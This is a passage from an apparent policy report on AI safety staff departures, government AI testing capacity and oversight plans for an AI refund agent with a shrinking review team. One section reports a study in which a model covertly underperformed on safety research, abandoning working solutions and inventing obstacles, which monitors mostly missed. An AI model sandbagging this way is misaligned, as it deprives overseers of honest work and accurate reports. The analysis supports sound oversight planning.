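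OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving the live monitoring of its models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). In the reply as Constantin gives it, OpenAI didn't say who took over Robinson's work. In the same week, the company shelved the launch of its Astra model because the model had failed OpenAI's own safety tests. This is the best public evidence that the tests could still stop a launch after the summer's departures, but it can't show whether the company had dropped any tests.

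Robinson described himself as "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". Growth alone could explain this, even without high turnover. If a company doubles its staff every year and nobody leaves, only about 9% of its employees have been there for at least three and a half years. The cause hardly matters for continuity, because either way few people remember why the company made its earlier decisions. Robinson had also led the drafting of the current version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which governs its tests for catastrophic risk, and some of what he knew about it was probably tacit.

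Some readers online dismissed the essay because he had presumably made a lot of money before he developed moral concerns. His shares might have influenced his motives, but they don't affect whether the monitoring system failed to stop a model.

The day before the essay appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that three safety researchers had left OpenAI. The company said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. Achiam, by then a former employee, objected that nobody could judge the decision without knowing what kind of information it was. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation. Even a justified dismissal usually leaves no time for a handover, so a team that depends on one person for a test is especially vulnerable.

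### What a safety framework could promise about staff

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that sets out which dangerous abilities they test for and what safeguards a model needs if it has them. These tests need staff to run them. If a developer loses staff, someone may also have to restrict a model's deployment, but Carlucci and colleagues found no role with that power in developers' public documents.

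A framework could deal with the most likely losses in advance:

| Loss | What the framework could require |
|---|---|
| The person who approves test results leaves | A named deputy who has already done the job |
| Only one person can still run a certain test | No launch that depends on the test until a second person qualifies |
| The author of a danger threshold leaves | A written reason for the threshold and a condition for changing it |
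| An evaluation is late | The launch waits, unless someone outside the product and research teams grants a recorded exception |

The rule on late evaluations would probably apply most often. Suppose a launch depends on tests in cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement, and each has a 90% chance of finishing on time. If the delays are independent, all three finish on time in 73% of launches, and in the other 27% somebody has to decide whether to wait. A manager who has promised a launch date will be tempted to treat the unfinished test as a formality, particularly if the last few models passed it.

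A deputy is cheaper than a second full team and may be enough for planned departures. OpenAI had a deputy in Jain, whether or not a rule required one. Axios and Engadget report who left and who took over, but neither mentions a rule requiring the company to slow down during the handover. A public rule of that kind would let outsiders see whether a launch had gone ahead before the replacement was ready.

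Companies may object that publishing staff numbers would help competitors recruit their scarcest experts. They could instead give the numbers to an auditor and publish only whether they met their own minimum. They could also reasonably resist a fixed number of evaluators, since better tools may let fewer people run more tests. Requiring two qualified people per test would still protect against losing one of them.

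### The US testing centre stops publishing

OpenAI said it was relying more on outside testers. One possible outside check is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a US Commerce Department division that assesses the safety of new AI models. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The Associated Press reported on the state of the US government's AI testing centre in November, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). In April a new director lost the job within days of starting, and the next one resigned after a few months. Since then the centre has had no permanent leader, and the head of its parent institute has also served as its acting director. Other staff have left too. The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart.

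The centre has also stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. This makes its capacity hard to judge, because outsiders can't tell whether it has too few people to finish its reports or has finished them and kept them private.

The Associated Press compares this with car testing, in which government researchers crash cars into walls, analyse the results and share them with the public. An AI testing centre may have good reasons to keep some details secret, such as how to get dangerous instructions out of a model. But it could still publish the names of the models it tested, the types of risk it covered and the tests it dropped for lack of staff. The vulnerability database did something similar when it marked flaws "Not Scheduled", so users at least knew which work they would have to do themselves.

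Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to President Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but pointed to the president's new Super Intelligence Force and to a risk report he had commissioned from his science advisers.

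The argument for closeness is worth taking seriously because the centre has so little money. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for other expenses, such as the computing power to run tests. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, and a powerful backer might secure these where years of expert advice have failed.

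However, more money would not quickly replace the lost expertise or make the centre independent. Congress could check within a year whether closeness to the White House helps. If it does, the centre should gain a permanent director and a larger budget, and start publishing again. If the centre gets the money but still publishes nothing, the critics' fear will look much more justified.

The centre's troubles also make OpenAI's departures more serious. In September Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but the administration has not said how it will monitor them. A company with fewer experienced safety staff would then be checking itself while the government's testers were also short of people. Both shortages may have the same cause, since people with the rare skills to test advanced models can choose among many employers.

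### Should safety staff leave or stay?

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies. The effect of a departure on oversight depends on the person's job. Losing the only person who can run a certain biology test weakens a check on AI, while losing a researcher who makes models more capable does not.

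When people resign on grounds of conscience, the mix of people who remain also changes. Suppose a company has ten reviewers, four of whom would object to a risky launch, and it picks three at random to review each launch. The chance that the panel includes at least one objector is 83%. If three of the four objectors resign, the chance falls to 43%. If the company then hires three replacements who would not object, it falls to 30%, even though the team is back to ten people and would still meet a minimum staffing requirement set at that number.

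The example assumes that an objection makes a difference. If managers always overrule objectors, staying achieves little and may make the company look more careful than it is. Someone who leaves can speak more freely to the public and to lawmakers, as Robinson did. His essay may have drawn more attention to OpenAI's failed controls than a thirteenth safety report would have, but he can no longer see whether the company fixes them.

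There is also evidence that insiders can still have an effect. People at OpenAI ran the tests that Astra failed and accepted the result, and the launch was shelved. If the people who knew how to run those tests had already left, the company might have launched the model on schedule. One case doesn't show that staying works in general, but resignations seem unlikely to have stopped that launch as directly.

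Whether resignations make an AI company safer depends largely on what it does next. A staffing trigger like the FAA's would slow the company's launches after a wave of resignations until it had trained replacements. Without one, launches can stay on schedule with weaker checks. Safety staff considering leaving could first ask for such a trigger, while the company still needs them. A refusal would be a much better reason to leave than a general worry about the industry.

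Staff who do decide to leave can give notice, train a successor and write down the reasons for the thresholds they set. The company can help by not cutting off their access on the day they resign, unless it has a specific security reason.

### Can AI replace the people who left?

The companies losing safety staff also have the most capable AI models, so they could try to replace those staff with the models. An AI reviewer works faster than a person and can check thousands of actions a day without getting tired. Within minutes, a company can start as many copies as it can afford, while a new employee needs months of training. In Anthropic's experiment, automatic review caught far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did.

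Safety research requires more than spotting a dangerous command, because the model has to work hard at a long task whose right answer nobody knows beforehand. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes underperformed on such research without disclosing it. Employees had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles.

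To measure this, OpenAI compared matched coding tasks that it presented either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was presented as capability research and about 10% when it was presented as safety research, a drop of more than a third. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI says that openly refusing many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right.

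A model that openly refused a task would damage oversight much less than one that did it badly. The refused task would go back to a person, who could do it or decide that nobody should, whereas badly done work looks finished. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this silent degradation, which is the kind that tired reviewers also produce.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap. A company that had tested Sol, found it reliable and then upgraded its automated safety researchers to Astra would have lost part of their output on such tasks without warning. Human staff rarely all change in the same way overnight. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI did not find the exact cause, so it can't be sure that the next model won't have the same problem.

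These results concern how well a model carries out research, and a model that does this badly might still be good at spotting another model's mistakes. But they suggest a useful test for AI reviewers. A company could give a reviewer the same faulty code twice, described once as part of a safety system and once as part of an ordinary product. If the reviewer finds fewer faults in one version, the description is affecting its review when it should not.

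Another possible safeguard is interpretability research, which tries to work out what a neural network is computing from its internal activity. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate this activity into text. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can still be useful as a second check because they may catch problems that don't show in what a model writes. But a company that dismissed its human reviewers, or failed to replace them, would in effect be using the tools as its primary defence.

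AI can still do most of the checking. Suppose a developer's agents take 10,000 actions a day, too many for any realistic number of people to check, and 20 of them are dangerous. An automatic monitor catches 17 of the 20 and wrongly flags 40 harmless actions, roughly the error rates Anthropic measured for its approval software. People then have 57 alerts to judge. At ten minutes each, that takes nine and a half hours, which two reviewers could cover with six hours a day each.

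Those two reviewers need more skill than the average member of a larger team, because the easy cases no longer reach them. If one leaves, the other can judge only 36 of the 57 alerts. Neither reviewer sees the three dangerous actions the monitor missed. A random check of 100 unflagged actions has only about a 3% chance of including one of them, so finding the first could take more than a month of daily checks.

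Planting known dangerous actions among the 10,000 would reveal the monitor's weaknesses much sooner. The team would need realistic examples, including some that the software would rate as harmless. Experienced safety staff are the best people to write them, so a company should ask them for a set before they leave.

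## A worked oversight plan for a shrinking review team

A company can decide before anyone resigns how its AI agent will operate with fewer reviewers. The plan below uses invented numbers to illustrate this for a larger version of the refund desk. The agent handles 20,000 requests a day, settles most of them itself and escalates 3%, or 600. The company has 20 reviewers who can each properly review 36 cases a day, so the escalations take up 83% of the team's daily capacity of 720.

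Then four reviewers leave. The other 16 can handle 576 cases a day, and the backlog grows by 24 a day.

### What the company could do about the shortage

A shortage of this size is easy to ignore because the backlog after 20 working days is 480 cases, less than one day's work. If the company waited to act until the oldest case was two days old, it would wait 48 working days.

| Response | Cases sent to reviewers per day | Capacity | Workload | Cost |
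|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 600 | 576 | 104% | The backlog grows by 24 a day |
| Escalate 2% of requests | 400 | 576 | 69% | 200 cases a day go unreviewed |
| Accept only 16,300 requests | 489 | 576 | 85% | 3,700 customers a day need another route |
| Limit only the cases that need review | 489 | 576 | 85% | 111 customers a day need another route |
| Train four recruits at once | 600 | 504 | 119% | The backlog grows by 96 a day during training |

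The reviewers could also keep up by cutting the average review from ten minutes to 9.6. Those 24 seconds probably matter little, but the same reasoning would cut reviews to 7.2 minutes once only 12 reviewers were left. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices that when promotions left examiners less time per application, they searched less, granted more patents and granted weaker ones.

Escalating 2% looks best on a dashboard, but it leaves 200 cases unreviewed, and the harm depends on which errors they contain. Suppose the agent is wrong in 5% of the 600 cases, or 30 a day, and reviewers catch 90% of the errors they see. If the errors are spread evenly, the 200 cases contain ten of them, and the company misses nine errors a day that its reviewers would have caught.

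Still, sending reviewers more cases than they can handle isn't always safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable with each case beyond a fixed limit. With a limit of 50 cases, 39% of dangerous actions got through when the software escalated everything, compared with 22% when it escalated 72% of actions. Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation can't show where a real reviewer's limit lies.

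The refund desk can calculate when rushing through all 600 cases becomes worse than carefully reviewing 400. Careful review catches 18 of the 30 errors, so rushing is worse only if its catch rate falls below 60%, which is unlikely at 9.6 minutes a case. But if the 200 least risky cases contain only three errors, carefully reviewing the other 400 catches about 24, and rushing is worse once its catch rate falls below 81%. The company should therefore audit those 200 cases before it decides to stop reviewing them, preferably while it still has a full team.

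Accepting only 16,300 requests would bring the workload down to 85%, but it would turn away thousands of customers whose refunds the agent could have settled alone. Limiting only the cases that need a reviewer is much better. The company still owes the customers over that limit an answer, and telling them to try again tomorrow would only hide the backlog. Ordinary customer service staff could handle these 111 requests without the agent. At 15 minutes each, this would take about five people, whereas handling the 3,700 requests turned away under the broader limit would take more than 150.

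Hiring is necessary but makes the shortage worse at first. If each of four recruits takes up half of a veteran's time, the team loses the equivalent of two reviewers. Suppose hiring takes 60 working days and training another 60. Without a limit on cases, the backlog reaches 7,200, and the full team needs 60 more days to clear it. The company should therefore hire and limit cases at the same time.

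### Four operating modes

Other services already use predefined levels of operation. Under the FAA's *Air Traffic Control Operational Readiness and Contingency Planning* (2024), an air traffic facility issues an "ATC-Alert" when it is still working normally but one more failure could interrupt its services. It declares "ATC-Limited" when, for example, it can no longer cover part of its airspace, and "ATC-Zero" when its own staff can no longer provide any services. Insufficient staffing is one of the listed triggers. NHS England's *Integrated operational pressures escalation levels (OPEL) framework 2024 to 2026* requires hospitals to report their pressures on a four-level scale.

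The refund desk could use four modes:

| | Normal | Reduced | Minimum | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload at full service | Up to 95% | Over 95%, up to 150% | Over 150%, up to 300% | Over 300% |
| Oldest waiting case | Up to 2 days | Over 2, up to 5 days | Over 5, up to 10 days | Over 10 days |
| Planted errors caught this week, out of 40 | 33 or more | 24–32 | 16–23 | 15 or fewer |
| Qualified reviewers present | 18 or more | 12–17 | 6–11 | 5 or fewer |
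| What the agent may do | Pay up to $200 and escalate the rest | Pay up to $200 and escalate no more than 85% of capacity | Pay double charges up to $50 and escalate urgent cases | Pay nothing |
| Who decides to enter the mode | Head of oversight | Shift lead, the same day | Shift lead or head of oversight | Any reviewer, or the software |
| How service returns | Already normal | All readings normal and workload below 90% for two weeks | All readings at the reduced level or better for a week | Cause found, outside auditor agrees, restart in minimum mode |

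The desk sets its mode by the worst of the four readings. Workload is the number of cases the agent would escalate at full service, divided by the number the reviewers present can handle. If the desk used the actual number of cases instead, its own limit would lower the reading to 85%, which would look normal even though the desk was still four people short.

Each reading can reveal a problem that the others miss. Workload rises on the day people leave, weeks before old cases pile up. An old case can show that the software is sending difficult disputes to someone on holiday. Planted errors test the quality of the reviews. The minimum number of reviewers matters even on a quiet day. Five people could handle 150 cases at 83% workload, but the group might include nobody who understands fraud.

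The response should also fit the cause. NHS England's *Appendix F* (2024) tells staff to tailor their actions to the particular pressure that is rising, even at the lowest of the four hospital levels. If the desk has all 20 reviewers but their catch rate falls, the 85% limit still allows 612 cases, so it changes nothing. The shift lead should then also have a second person check large refunds. If 60 of the 600 cases are large, the extra checks fit into the team's spare time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed planted errors could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining.

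In minimum mode, the agent's own spending limit falls from $200 to $50, since fewer people are available to notice a fault afterwards. The desk also needs a rule for cases that nobody answers in time. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for controlling AI agents, gives the example of a purchase order over €50,000 that the software holds for ten minutes and then refuses if no manager has approved it. For a refund, the agent should instead keep the money and leave the request open, because refusing could punish a customer for the company's lack of staff.

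Entering a more restricted mode should be easier than leaving it. *AI Mode Switcher*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, gives the example of Baidu's autonomous minibus, where a staff member takes over simply by braking. A reviewer at the refund desk should likewise be able to stop the agent with one button.

Returning to normal needs more care. NSPE, an American society of professional engineers, describes a driverless mining truck that stopped when it lost its connection. The operator of a nearby excavator got out during the outage. When the connection returned, the truck started moving by itself, reversed and hit the excavator. Nobody was hurt. At the refund desk, the head of oversight should therefore be able to restore service only after a good reading, and service should never resume automatically.

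### From four resignations back to normal

On the day the four reviewers leave, the workload reading is 104% and only 16 qualified people are present. The shift lead enters reduced mode and limits escalated cases to 489 a day. When the recruits arrive, capacity falls to 504 a day and the limit falls to 428, so customer service has to handle 172 requests a day. Recruits don't count as qualified until they have caught an acceptable share of planted errors on their own.

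After 120 working days the team is back to 20. The head of oversight then waits for two weeks of good readings and raises the limit in steps, from 489 to 545 and then to 600, with a week at each step. If reviewers start missing errors at 545, she can go back to 489 without closing the whole service again.

The company should also stop changing the agent during the shortage, except to fix faults, because reviewers have to learn how each new version goes wrong. But Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep building features during a freeze, the unreleased changes pile up and almost inevitably cause a series of broken releases afterwards. The company should therefore release its delayed changes one at a time and repeat the planted-error test after each.

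### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose reviewers normally catch 90% of planted errors, and the company wants to know quickly if this falls to 70%. If they catch each error with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that they miss exactly *m* out of *n* is

C(*n*, *m*) × (1 − *p*)^*m* × *p*^(*n* − *m*),

where C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose which *m* errors they miss. Adding up these chances shows how often a given alarm would go off:

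| Planted errors | Alarm if reviewers catch | Chance of a false alarm at 90% | Chance of an alarm at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 or fewer | 7% | 62% |
| 20 | 15 or fewer | 4% | 76% |
| 33 | 26 or fewer | 4% | 91% |
| 40 | 32 or fewer | 4% | 94% |

About 33 planted errors are enough to detect the fall nine times out of ten, and 40 leave some margin. The desk can plant eight a day and run the test once a week. It should expect about two false alarms a year. Testing the latest 40 every day would produce more false alarms, because each extra test could raise one by chance.

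A smaller fall is harder to detect. If the catch rate drops to 80%, the alarm has about a 56% chance of going off in any given week and an 81% chance of doing so at least once in two weeks. The company needs to know its normal catch rate to notice a change. If that rate is 90%, planting 200 errors over the first five weeks would measure it to within about four percentage points.

These numbers apply to the whole team. Each reviewer sees only two planted errors a week, so collecting 40 for one person would take 20 weeks. The software must also block payment when someone approves a planted refund, or the test will cost money.

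Invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Reid and colleagues suggest also using past cases. The desk would first give people plenty of time to work out the right answers, then mix the cases into an ordinary day's work and compare the results. The difference would show how much reviewers miss because of their workload.

### Deputies and written reasons

The 16 remaining reviewers may include nobody who understands household accounts. Suppose five of the original 20 were each the only expert in a different important area. If four people leave at random, the desk has a 72% chance of losing at least one of these areas. With two experts per area, and nobody covering more than one, the chance falls to 16%. The real risk is probably higher, because colleagues who work closely together may leave together.

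*Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) warns that a team can look well coordinated while every difficult case ends up with the same specialist. The refund desk can check its log for this. If one person settles nearly all disputes within households, someone else should start taking half of them.

The shift lead, the head of oversight, the person who writes the planted errors and the engineer who can switch off the agent need deputies too. Each deputy should do the job for a full week every quarter, because being listed as a deputy doesn't mean someone has the right passwords or knows whom to call.

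For each threshold, the desk should also record who owns it, who approved it, when it took effect and how it has changed, as *SARC* recommends. It should add the reason and what would justify a change. A note on the planted-error threshold might read:

The team enters reduced mode when it catches fewer than 33 of the week's 40 planted errors. At a normal catch rate of 90%, this happens by chance about one week in 24. The team recalculates the threshold if its normal catch rate or the difficulty of the planted errors changes.

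A future manager who wants to lower the threshold to 28 could then see that, at that threshold, a team with a true catch rate of 70% would pass the test about half the time.

### Rehearsing each mode

A fallback state that nobody has tried may not work. myctrl.tools' *GV-6.2-006* reproduces US government guidance that organisations should have procedures for testing generative AI fallbacks, which may include manual processing. At 15 minutes a request, 20 reviewers can handle 480 of the refund agent's requests a day by hand, or 2.4% of the total. The company has to decide in advance which 480 come first, and a rehearsal would show whether reviewers can find them.

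| Mode | Rehearsal | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced | One morning a quarter, with the case limit on | Time until customer service takes over the extra requests |
| Minimum | Two hours twice a year, with eight reviewers | Whether urgent cases get an answer the same day |
| Stopped | One quiet hour a year, with the agent off | Time to stop every payment and to restart safely |

The company also needs to test normal mode, to check that people notice when a trigger goes off. Once a quarter, someone outside the desk could enter a false staffing figure and time how long it takes anyone to act.

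Some problems with a plan are easier to find on paper than in practice. In *Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018), two Google engineers work through invented incidents to see how a written policy handles awkward cases. The refund team could discuss what happens if the workload stays at 94% for a month, or if the shift lead is one of the people who resign.

Each air traffic facility must hold at least one exercise a year, based on a normal operating day, with the neighbouring facility that would support it. A real ATC-Zero event doesn't count, which is sensible because nobody can pause during a real emergency to find out why a step failed. After an exercise, the manager must track the lessons and assigned actions. The refund desk should include the customer service staff who would take its extra requests in its exercises, and give each problem an owner and a deadline.

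Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi also propose trials in which researchers would introduce controlled errors or temporarily remove the AI, then record whether people notice, whether help arrives and how long recovery takes. This is still a proposal, so it doesn't show that rehearsals work. The nearest evidence they cite comes from training in personal resilience at work, which had a small effect soon afterwards (0.26 standard deviations) and almost none later (0.07). Coping with stress is a different skill from switching operating modes, but the result is a reason to repeat rehearsals rather than rely on a single success.

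### Does withdrawing the service do more harm than good?

A customer who needs a refund to pay her rent gains nothing from a careful review that comes two weeks late. If the agent is right in the great majority of cases, restricting it could hurt more people than its mistakes do.

This objection is strong against stopping the agent and weaker against reduced mode. When the agent stops, at least 97% of customers have to wait. In reduced mode after four resignations, about 0.6% of customers (111 out of 20,000) have to use another route. A company that restricts the agent early is less likely to have to stop it later. It can also reserve a share of its manual capacity for customers in hardship.

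*Flow-by-Flow* argues that a right to submit something doesn't include a right to have it processed immediately. This argument is easier to accept for a patent application than for money a company already owes.

It also matters who pays for the agent's mistakes. If the agent sometimes refunds too much, the company could defensibly accept those losses during a shortage to keep customers from waiting, provided it set a daily limit on the losses and audited a sample of the payments. Accepting wrongly refused refunds would not be defensible, because customers would then lose money due to the company's staff shortage.

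### Will managers suspend costly triggers?

A manager under pressure in December can easily decide that 104% is close enough to 95%, or count recruits as qualified a month early, and probably will if they can do it quietly.

Google's software teams have a similar problem, since stopping new releases is unpopular. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) allows a service 1,000 errors per million requests over four weeks. If the service exceeds this limit, the team halts all changes except urgent fixes and security repairs until the service meets its target again. The policy says it is not a punishment and gives a date for its next revision. Disputes go to the chief technology officer.

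Naming exceptions in advance is a good idea because people are likely to ignore a rule that allows none. The refund desk could let the head of oversight suspend a trigger for up to five working days, with a written reason that goes to an outside auditor the same day. Disputes should go to someone who isn't responsible for refunds. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend removing targets for the volume of work and keeping oversight away from people who benefit when the AI's output is approved.

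The auditor should recalculate the readings from the original records every month. If the workload exceeded 95% on nine days and the desk was in reduced mode on only six of them, the company has to explain the other three. Software can do much of this comparison. *SARC* describes a program that checks an agent's log against its written rules without access to the AI model. The program can show whether the company followed its rules, but not whether the rules were good. The auditor should therefore also plant a few errors and ask about every threshold that has changed.

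The auditor also needs a way to act. In air traffic control, the support facility or the national command centre can declare ATC-Zero for a facility that doesn't respond. The refund company could let its auditor put the agent into reduced mode if the desk has ignored a trigger for two days. The chief executive could still overrule her, but would have to do it openly.

Managers may also act on a trigger so often that it loses its meaning. In October 2025 a member of the British parliament asked how the government could guarantee patient safety when a hospital trust was "regularly at OPEL 4", the highest level of pressure. The minister's reply, *Patients* (Smyth, 2025), described how the system supports a coordinated response. The refund desk should limit reduced mode to about 150 working days, enough for hiring, training and a gradual return. After that, the company would have to add staff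 or permanently reduce its service.

### Is spare capacity a waste?

On an ordinary day the full team can do 120 more reviews than it needs to, which is the work of more than three people. A manager looking for savings could reasonably ask why the company pays for the extra staff.

Much of this time is already in use. Planted errors take eight reviews a day and a 5% audit takes 30. If each reviewer also handles three cases a day without seeing the agent's proposal, at 15 minutes each, the extra time equals another 30 reviews. That leaves time for 52 more reviews a day, enough to cover one absent colleague but not two. When two people are away, the desk should postpone the unaided practice first and keep the planted errors, because they show whether reviewers still catch mistakes.

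Ordinary turnover also reduces spare capacity. Suppose a fifth of the reviewers leave each year and each replacement takes 120 working days, or about half a working year. On average, two of the 20 posts will then lack a trained reviewer. If people leave independently, four or more posts will lack one about 14% of the time, so the shortage in this example is not unusual. To have 20 trained reviewers on average, the company needs about 22 posts.

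How much spare capacity is worth paying for depends on how much harm a missed error can do. A company whose agent refunds cinema tickets might sensibly keep less, but it should allow for growth. If escalations rise by 30% a year, the team of 20 will pass 95% workload in six months and reach its limit in about eight months, even if nobody leaves. According to *Flow-by-Flow*, doubling capacity at that rate of growth would postpone the limit by only 2.6 years. The company therefore also has to reduce how many cases need a reviewer, for example by fixing the billing faults that charge customers twice.
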